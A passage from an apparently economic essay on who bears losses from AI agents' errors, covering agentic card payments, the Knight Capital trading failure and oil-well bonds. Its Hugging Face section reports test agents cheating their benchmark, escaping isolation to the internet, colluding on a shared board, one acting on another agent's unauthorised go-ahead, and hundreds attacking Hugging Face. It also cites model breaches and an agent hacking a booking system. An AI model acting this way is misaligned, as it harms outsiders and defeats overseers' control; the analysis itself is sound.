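The Visa and Mastercard projects reported in 2026 deal with identifying agents and recording what customers want, not with paying for mistakes. Both companies are working with Ant on a common way to identify agents. EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared technical specifications, has published a draft framework for sending a customer's intent along with the payment. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo asked for comments by 30 September. Visa and Mastercard already offer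 zero liability on most US consumer cards, which removes the remaining 50 dollars a cardholder could owe, but only for unauthorized payments.

Consumers and merchants disagree about who should pay. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026), an interview with a Mastercard executive, PYMNTS chief executive Karen Webster says that consumers expect protection whatever happens, while merchants think the agent's provider should be liable. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* suggests that the question of who is liable could also determine which payment providers companies trust.

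### Selection by issuers and insurers

Refunding customers need not let careless agents go unpenalized, because the issuer or insurer that takes the loss can charge more to cover them or refuse to cover them at all. It also sees far more purchases than any one customer, so it can more easily tell which agents are careless. Suppose one agent buys the wrong thing in 2% of purchases and another in 0.5%. A customer who makes 20 purchases with the first agent has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing a mistake. An issuer that sees 1,000 purchases by each agent can expect about 20 mistakes from the first and 5 from the second.

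The customer will act on this difference only if it affects what she pays. On average, mistakes cost 18 dollars per purchase with the careless agent and 4.50 dollars with the careful one. If the careless agent is 5 dollars cheaper to run per purchase, a customer who bears her own losses still saves 8.50 dollars per purchase by choosing the careful one.

If the issuer refunds every mistake and recovers the cost through a flat charge on all agent purchases, the customer saves 5 dollars by choosing the careless agent. Other customers have the same incentive. If each agent makes half the purchases, the charge starts at 11.25 dollars, and it rises towards 18 as customers switch to the careless agent. If the issuer instead charges 18 dollars for a purchase by the careless agent and 4.50 for one by the careful agent, the careful agent is again 8.50 cheaper.

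The issuer can select agents in place of the customer if it can tell careful agents from careless ones and either charges more for the careless ones or refuses them. American Express could do this by keeping careless agents off its register. Tearsheet, a financial trade publication, describes American Express's promise as pricing and absorbing a new category of risk, but the published terms mention no charge that varies with the agent. The terms do discourage customers from relying on refunds, by requiring a clear instruction and an attempt to return the goods.

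*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more complete scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard, proposed by researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies. An agent's provider would post collateral before the agent could handle a customer's money, and an underwriter could charge a premium and repay the customer if the agent failed. The collateral matters for selection because it puts some of the provider's own money at risk. But the researchers expect accurate pricing to be the main bottleneck. Agents also change often, so 1,000 purchases by last month's model may not show how well this month's will perform.

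Card issuers' refusals have been less selective than the argument assumes. Mint, citing unnamed sources, reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents when customers give them their card details, while agents are using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. JPMorgan seems to be rejecting this way of paying regardless of which agent uses it. Executives at other large banks told Mint that it is difficult or impossible to identify agents and block them. An issuer that can't tell which agent made a purchase can't price the risk of that agent's mistakes. It also has less reason to try if it can pass the 900-dollar loss to the seller through a chargeback.

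Competition could also weaken selection. Farooq Malik, who runs the payments company Rain, told Mint that "it's a land grab right now". To win a share of this market, an issuer might knowingly pay for careless agents' mistakes for a while. Its shareholders and other customers would then supply the outside resources that Friedman made an exception for.

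## Knight Capital: a trading program without a working cap

Knight Capital Group was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its trading programs sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. Most mistaken trades on a stock exchange stand, unlike mistaken card payments, which a bank can often refund. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but it chose and sent orders on Knight's behalf, and no working cap limited what it could lose.

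The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against Knight's brokerage subsidiary. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### The missed server

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

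In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

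When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server could buy them and then keep buying in Knight's name. From 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

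Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when the firm's systems sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they didn't usually read messages of that type. Later, while trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

### Limits that didn't stop orders

The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a limit of 2 million dollars on its total positions, but nothing connected this limit to the router. The positions reached 6.65 billion dollars in 45 minutes. At that average pace, about 2.5 million dollars a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the account filling up, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Bhardwaj and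 colleagues found the same fault in their own agent software, which had a time limit that no code enforced.

US regulation already required Knight to have a cap that worked. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and most of it took effect in July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for a customer or for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject orders of an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

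The rule requires only an "appropriate" threshold and gives no figure, so a firm can formally comply with a cap too high to protect it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists unreasonable thresholds among the faults FINRA finds at firms.

A firm also can't cap a trading loss as directly as a shopper caps a purchase, because it doesn't know the loss until it has sold the shares, so it has to cap its positions instead. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up. At that ratio, a firm willing to lose $5 million would need to stop the router at roughly $73 million of positions, about 30 seconds into a fault like this one. It would also have to count orders sent but not yet filled. Knight's limits for its trading groups left these out, and a similar gap let Khan's parallel sub-agents overspend.

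The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars and made it hire an independent consultant to review its software releases and trading limits. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the market.

### Who bore the loss

Published figures for the loss differ slightly. Knight first estimated it at 440 million dollars, as The Trade reported the next day. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, puts the trading loss at 457.6 million, or 468.1 million with legal and professional costs. The SEC puts the loss from the trades alone at more than 460 million, slightly above Knight's 457.6 million.

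Knight was the first to bear the loss, which was nearly two and a half times its pre-tax profit for 2011. The loss was less than a third of its equity, 1.46 billion dollars at the end of that year, so the firm was still solvent on paper. But customers and trading partners lost confidence, and Knight ran short of cash. According to Knight Capital Group (2012), this crisis would have threatened its ability to operate if it had not raised new capital. In *Exhibit 99.1* to a company filing, its auditor expressed substantial doubt that it could continue as a going concern. A trading firm can evidently come close to going out of business long before its losses use up its net worth.

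If the fault had continued at the same rate for about two and a half hours, the loss would have exceeded Knight's equity. Because of limited liability, trading partners and other creditors would then have borne the excess. A budget cap on a broker therefore protects outsiders as well as the broker, and the SEC cited both protections as reasons for adopting the rule.

Knight's existing shareholders then bore losses through dilution. On 6 August, six financial firms, including the trading firm Getco, invested 400 million dollars in exchange for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at about 1.50 dollars each. Those ordinary shares would make up 73% of the company, according to HousingWire's *Knight Capital rises investors rescue brokerage through 400 million stock sale*. An investor who had owned 1% of Knight would own about 0.27% after the conversion.

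The rescuers' conversion price was far below Knight's earlier share price. The shares had closed between 11.55 and 13.51 dollars in the second quarter, and even in the third they never closed below 2.40. The annual report shows a 2012 net loss of 347.1 million dollars for the company but 722.7 million for its ordinary shareholders. Nearly all of the difference is the value the rescuers gained from the low conversion price. The company's net loss was smaller than its trading loss partly because of a tax benefit of 189.6 million dollars, so the public bore some of the loss too.

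Getco then merged with Knight on 1 July 2013. HousingWire's *Knight Capital Group Completes Merger with Getco* gives an original estimate of $3.75 a share for Knight's shareholders, less than a third of the price in the spring of 2012. At that price, the rescuers' 267 million shares would have been worth about $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013) reports that Thomas Joyce, who had run Knight since 2002, resigned two days after the merger.

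This comes close to selection by exit, because Knight's owners lost most of their money and then their independent company. But the brokerage subsidiary that had run the router, where the fault arose, suffered far less and survived. GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) announced that the two firms' NYSE market-making units, which stand ready to buy and sell particular shares, would trade through it. Many customers had come back within two months. Some had a stake in keeping Knight open, including two of its rescuers, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. Stifel had sent Knight 38% of its market orders in NYSE-listed shares in the previous quarter, and TD Ameritrade had sent 9%, according to Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor*.

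### Cancelled trades and harm to outsiders

Knight would have lost less if the NYSE had cancelled more of the trades. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. NPR reported that even in those six, it cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price.

Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it cancel more of the trades, and that the SEC refused. A cancelled trade, rather like a chargeback, moves the loss to the other party, who may already have sold the shares. The refusal left the loss with Knight, whose software had caused it.

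Some outsiders were nevertheless worse off. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. According to the SEC, some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, but it gives no total for either group.

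The traders who dealt with Knight gained as a group, since its trading losses were their profits. An investor who bought at an inflated price from someone other than Knight lost money, and the fine didn't help that investor because it went to the US Treasury. Knight said the faulty orders hadn't harmed its clients, but most of the people trading those stocks that morning were presumably not its clients.

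### If a 5-million-dollar cap had worked

If a working cap had stopped the router after a loss of 5 million dollars, Knight would have lost less than ten days' profit at its 2011 rate and survived easily. It would also have kept a release process in which one technician could update its trading servers without anyone checking the work, and on its 2011 earnings it could have taken the same loss 37 times a year and still made a profit.

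A cap can therefore keep a bad deployer in business. The principal still bears the loss, as the simple view says, but the cap prevents a loss large enough to eliminate the principal. The effect of a loss's size generally depends on the firm's capital and its rivals. Knight would have survived a loss of 5 million dollars, but losing 457.6 million dollars led to a change of owner.

Joyce thought firms should have this kind of protection. In the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012), he argued that there was "no reason to put a firm at risk" because people there had made a big mistake. He was discussing the rules for undoing trades. Undoing Knight's trades would have protected it at other traders' expense, while a cap would have protected it at nobody's expense, but either measure would have weakened selection by exit.

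A defender of caps can reply that a small, visible loss leads to repair, so selection works by replacing faulty programs instead of driving firms out of the market. A router that suddenly stops trading is also much harder to ignore than 97 emails. After a capped loss, Knight would almost certainly have found the missed server and deleted Power Peg.

Knight might not have gone much further, judging by its response to an earlier loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks ran a weekend test and then mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems, one of which sent millions of them ten months later.

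This is good evidence that a loss of about the size of the imagined cap didn't reform Knight, but poor evidence about firms in general. The later disaster gave the SEC a reason to look into Knight's earlier mistakes. A firm that fixed its whole release process after losing $7.5 million would probably never appear in such an SEC order.

In the counterfactual, Knight has a working cap but still releases software carelessly, a combination that may be unusual. A firm that tests whether its limits stop orders probably tests its software releases too, so voluntary caps may mostly protect firms that deserve to survive. A legal requirement weakens this link between caps and careful testing, because careless firms must also install caps. But the rule also requires firms to review their controls every year, to try to force repairs that a small loss might not prompt.

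Exit also does damage that has little to do with the original fault. The August loss forced Knight to reassess the value of its other businesses, and it wrote off 143.0 million dollars. The division that held its bond-trading and asset-management businesses accounted for 131.1 million of this, and market making, where Knight recorded the trading loss, for only 11.9 million. Some of those assets may already have been overvalued, so the router's fault may not explain the whole write-off. Raising the rescue money cost another 40.5 million dollars in fees and expenses, which did nothing to improve the software. Market discipline could not be limited to the release process, and Knight's reverse-mortgage business, whose results had improved that year, also went into the merger.

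## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: harm that no spending cap measures

Knight's losses occurred in its own trading account, so a working limit on that account could have stopped them. Agents can also do harm without spending their principal's money. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They got in through exposed login details and software flaws, so a cap on purchases would not have stopped them.

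### Days of work for no extra points

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone set up a shared message board, reached the internet and searched for answers.

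Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checks how a model finds its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. In many cases, the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this false belief, so their persistence was a mistake rather than incoherence in the strict sense.

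Other behaviour looks less consistent. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give. Some shopping agents in Wu and colleagues' experiment similarly misread their authority.

### Would a smaller budget have helped?

Omohundro's traveller, driving in circles, paid for his own fuel, but other people breathed the exhaust. Similarly, OpenAI paid for the computing in the ExploitGym runs, but the intrusion harmed outsiders. That harm, H, would have been the same if OpenAI had set each agent's purchasing budget, B, at zero.

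A cap on compute might have done more. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat on the test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Limiting the length of runs could have stopped many of these efforts before the agents reached Hugging Face.

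But a spending cap would have been a crude safeguard. A tight cap would have spoiled a test of the models' full capabilities, and an hour of computing costs the same whether an agent spends it on the task or on breaking into another company. The agents also pooled their work. If each of 1,200 agents had 100 dollars of computing, the group would have had 120,000 dollars, and what one agent posted on the board would have remained useful to the others after its allowance ran out.

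Spending was also a poor measure of harm in other incidents that year. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A week later, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Unauthorized access requires no purchase, and publishing a package is normally free, so a lower spending cap would probably have made little difference in any of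 these cases.

A much smaller incident shows how harm to outsiders can benefit the principal. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user got what he wanted and lost nothing, so he had no reason to replace the agent unless he disapproved of its method.

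### Who paid for the damage

Hugging Face bore the first costs. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced login details, added security controls and hired outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried for this blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an openly available model on its own computers. The disclosure doesn't give the cost of any of this work.

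Some of the loss fell on Hugging Face's customers and users. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in for them. If 100,000 users had each spent five minutes doing this, they would have lost more than 8,000 hours together, but no user would sue over such a small individual loss.

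OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They only read data in two of the accounts, stored data in a third, and relayed their traffic through the fourth.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and the full records of what the agents had done. By 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). The sum was an opening request, so it is poor evidence of what the attack cost. Delangue chose to ask for computing instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

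Hugging Face had still taken no legal action around the start of October, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. By then Nvidia had bought the company. The former owners bore any uncompensated loss if the purchase price reflected the damage; otherwise, Nvidia took it on.

OpenAI did help in kind, by working with Hugging Face on the investigation and letting Hugging Face's staff use its models for cyber defence through a programme for trusted users. This may have been worth a good deal to Hugging Face, because commercial models had just refused to help its investigators. Neither company has published a value for the help.

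OpenAI also suffered losses. The agents caused an outage in one of its internal services and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, moved staff to safety work and used more computing power for monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

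The attack caused only part of this delay. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards partly because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports that in late September OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. It might have delayed that model even without the July attack, so counting the whole delay as a penalty for the attack would overstate the pressure on OpenAI.

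### Lawsuits without the victim

The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The group says its own loss is the time it diverted to educating regulators and the public about the attack. It seeks a court order against unauthorized access and unsafe practices, plus its legal costs, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

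The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states jointly demanded information from the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

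California asks for a penalty of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities, so each violation could cost them 5,000 dollars together. The total depends on what a court counts:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each time OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing, by its own count | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
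| Each customer misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The million customers are an assumption, but California does allege that OpenAI misled its users. Hugging Face's repair bill isn't part of any of these totals. The penalties would exceed the 100 million dollars that Delangue requested only if the court found more than 20,000 violations, and any civil penalty would go to the government.

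The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it calls unlawful. That sum needn't match the victims' losses either, and OpenAI may have earned nothing from a research model it never meant to release. California and the law group are seeking court orders that could matter more, because they would change how OpenAI tests its agents.

A suit by Hugging Face would come closer to making OpenAI bear the actual loss. A recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. But Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not they were careless, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence.

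OpenAI's own findings might help it do so. The company says it wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, and that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What made OpenAI act

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled the later outage didn't know how significant this was.

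The outage on 4 July disrupted OpenAI's work, and its security team opened an incident the next day. The team removed exposed login details, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Like Knight after its 2011 loss, OpenAI quickly repaired what had broken but did not fix the wider fault.

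The attack on Hugging Face led to much broader changes. When OpenAI trains or tests a model with access to tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a follow-up test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

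These changes may have cost OpenAI more than the attack cost Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI was under heavy pressure even though Hugging Face had received no known payment. The simple view of liability limits leaves out this possibility because it includes only the damages a deployer must pay. OpenAI had other reasons to respond, including the attack on its own systems and the risk that a more capable model would do more damage.

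This kind of pressure also depends on someone tracing the harm to its source. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July because of one of its own security alerts, but according to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion, and then OpenAI would have faced no public pressure, however large the loss.

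California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but made only 27 of the incidents public. Not all of the incidents were cyberattacks, and some may have harmed nobody, but customers and investors can't react to the undisclosed ones.

Customers had little direct reason to leave over the attack anyway, since OpenAI says it didn't affect their data or its products. Compensation wouldn't have threatened the company's survival either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that AI companies in California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The computing that Delangue requested was worth about 0.05% of that half. These figures don't show whether investors minded the attack, but outside funding on this scale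 makes Friedman's exception hard to ignore.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out also matters for selection. Alchian's firms only had to do better than their actual competitors, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins. A customer who left OpenAI for either would be moving to another company whose agents had attacked outsiders. If a court imposed costly precautions on OpenAI alone, business could shift to rivals with the same fault. Applying the same rules to every laboratory would give none of them that advantage.

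## Oil drillers and chemical plants: liability that ends with the firm's assets

OpenAI could have paid for the damage to Hugging Face if a court had ordered it to. A ten-person company whose agents did the same damage might have been judgment-proof, meaning it had almost nothing to pay with. We have little evidence yet on how such companies run their agents, but economists have studied oil drillers and chemical plants in the same position.

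The economist Steven Shavell analysed this position in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm worth 1 million dollars runs a plant that could do 10 million dollars of harm. An accident would bankrupt the firm, but it couldn't cost the firm more than the 1 million it owns. So the firm takes care as if the possible harm were 1 million. If x is what it spends on care each year and p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, the firm minimizes

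x + p(x) · min(H, C)

where H is the harm, as before, and the liability limit C is now the firm's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes x + p(x) · H.

Suppose a yearly inspection costs 50,000 dollars and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents 100,000 dollars of harm a year, so it is worth having. But it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only 10,000 dollars, so the firm skips it.

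The limit also gives firms that can't pay for a whole accident a price advantage over firms that can. A rival with enough assets to pay in full would buy the inspection, and would bear 150,000 dollars a year in care and expected damages. The firm worth 1 million spends nothing on inspections and expects to pay 20,000 in damages, so it can charge less than its rival while doing more harm. An accident would put it out of business, but with a 2% chance of one each year, it has about a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years without one.

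### Texas requires a bond

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, which means removing old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths to prevent leaks. If the operator has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the well becomes an orphan, and generally nobody plugs it unless the government pays.

Many Texas operators were so small that they had little to lose by abandoning their wells. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, by the economist Judson Boomhower, shows that between 1996 and early 2002 the smallest fifth each had revenue of less than about 27,000 dollars a year. It estimates the damage from one orphan well at 119,900 dollars, more than four years of that revenue. The estimate is rough, because about nine-tenths of it comes from multiplying a 3% chance of polluting groundwater by a cost of 4.3 million dollars, which is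 based on a survey of what households would pay to avoid such pollution.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to provide financial security. This could be cash, a bank's letter of credit, or a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator fails in its duties. The rule applied to each operator when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

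Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure what happens when it is harder for firms to escape liability through bankruptcy. The data cover about 10,500 operators and come from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas. The commission had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. This let Boomhower compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with the output of similar firms that didn't yet, in any month of that year.

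Many small firms left the industry around the time the bond took effect. These figures give the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each year, counted from March.

| Firms by size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
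| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points in each of the two smallest groups and hardly at all among the largest firms. After accounting for oil prices, Boomhower attributes roughly five to seven points of the overall rate in 2002 to the bond. A comparison with Louisiana, where the exit rate didn't jump, gives an estimate of 7.5 points.

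Some of these firms might have exited soon anyway. Exit averaged 8% a year from 1998 to 2001 and 5.6% from 2003 to 2005, and the total shortfall over those last three years is about as large as the extra exit in 2002. The bond may have made weak firms exit sooner, or it may have left a sounder group of firms that were less likely to fail.

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms when they became subject to the bond. In the years before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, though some high-cost production stopped altogether. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases (the units in which Texas records production) changed operator in the year the bond took effect, compared with about 9% in neighbouring years. For their high-quality leases, the rate was 12.8%, compared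 with 3.9%. These transfers clustered around the month when the operator needed its bond.

### Less damage, and a small bond

Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month in total before the change and about three afterwards. Weighted by the number of leases each firm ran, orphaned wells per lease fell by 65% among all departing firms and 76% among the smaller ones. Violations of the rules on water protection and prompt plugging fell by 25% overall and 33% among smaller firms. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases) fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison.

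The result for orphan wells is the most convincing because a bond directly affects whether a departing firm plugs its wells. The blowout result is weaker, partly because Boomhower counts the fall in blowouts from June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond under the new rule. Some of that fall would have to come from firms preparing early. About half of the blowout records also lacked the permit number needed to match them reliably to a firm, so the estimate covers the whole state and can't show whether careless firms left or careful ones improved.

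Violations seem to have fallen partly because drillers adopted better practices and partly because the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study. So the worst drillers were more likely to leave once Texas had ensured that more of the liability could be paid.

But the bonds Texas required could still fall far short of cleanup costs. Section 91.1042 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, as it stood in 2023, set the bond at $25,000 for an operator with ten or fewer wells, which is $2,500 a well for an operator with ten. Boomhower puts the average cost of plugging a Texas well and cleaning up the site at $14,300. An operator with ten wells that compared only these two per-well figures would still give up the bond and leave the wells.

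The surety's judgement of the operator probably explains much of the difference. Sureties base premiums on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. They are ordinarily entitled to recover from the operator whatever they pay the state, so they have reason to avoid operators that have no money or are likely to cause trouble. Requiring a 25,000-dollar bond could therefore exclude an operator whose wells might do much more damage than that. A card issuer that refused purchases by careless AI agents would screen agents in the same way.

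This kind of selection also has drawbacks. A surety that looks at assets as well as conduct may turn away a careful firm because it is poor. And the firms that left in 2002 instead of renewing their licences had never bought the new bond, so the state still had to deal with any wells they orphaned. Exit stops a firm from causing further losses through carelessness, but it leaves others to bear any past losses the firm can't pay for.

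In Texas, the bond worked against firms that were careless or short of assets, which is not evidence about firms with incoherent policies. Leaving an unprofitable well unplugged can be a consistent way to make money if somebody else will pay for the leak. A driller with cyclic preferences would have wasted its own money under either rule, and the market could have punished it for that without any bond.

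The bond didn't permanently solve the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas had more than 150,000 inactive wells and nearly 8,900 orphaned wells, some of which now channel underground water. At least eight wells had burst with brine since October 2024. The state must start enforcing new plugging rules in September 2027.

A flat bond also covers less per well as an operator adds wells. Texas requires $250,000 from any operator with 100 or more wells, which is $2,500 per well for an operator with 100 and $250 for one with 1,000. The federal government requires more on its own land, at least $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. That would pay to clean up seven wells at the average cost of $71,000 given by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a watchdog group.

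### Selling old wells to firms with less to lose

A large company that expects to pay for plugging its wells can avoid the cost by selling them. Suppose an old well will earn another 20,000 dollars and then cost 50,000 to plug. The well is worth minus 30,000 dollars to a large company that will have to plug it, but plus 10,000 to a small buyer that plans to forfeit a 10,000-dollar bond and leave it unplugged.

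The two firms together gain 40,000 dollars if the small one takes the well. The whole gain comes from plugging costs that the bond won't cover and the small firm will leave to the state, not from running the well any better. The large company could even pay the small firm to take the well and still come out ahead.

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, looked for signs of such sales among hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, excluding several large corporate mergers, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

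Low-value wells change hands more often and tend to move to smaller firms. A well at the 25th percentile of expected revenue is about two percentage points more likely to change operator in a given year than one at the 75th. The buyer is usually larger than the seller for wells in the top quarter by value, and usually smaller for the rest.

Non-producing wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely than others to have been plugged five years later. The gap varies with the size of the firms. The next figures show roughly how many points less likely a well was to be plugged than one that a large firm had kept:

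| Original operator | Well kept | Well sold to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 0 | 9 |
| Medium firm | 3 | 9 |
| Small firm | 4 | 13 |

Small firms plug fewer of their wells even when no sale is involved, but the current operator's size would explain only about 4 points of the 9-point gap for wells that large firms sold to small ones. The rest could be because sellers get rid of the wells that are most expensive to clean up, or because some buyers specialize in collecting wells they don't intend to plug.

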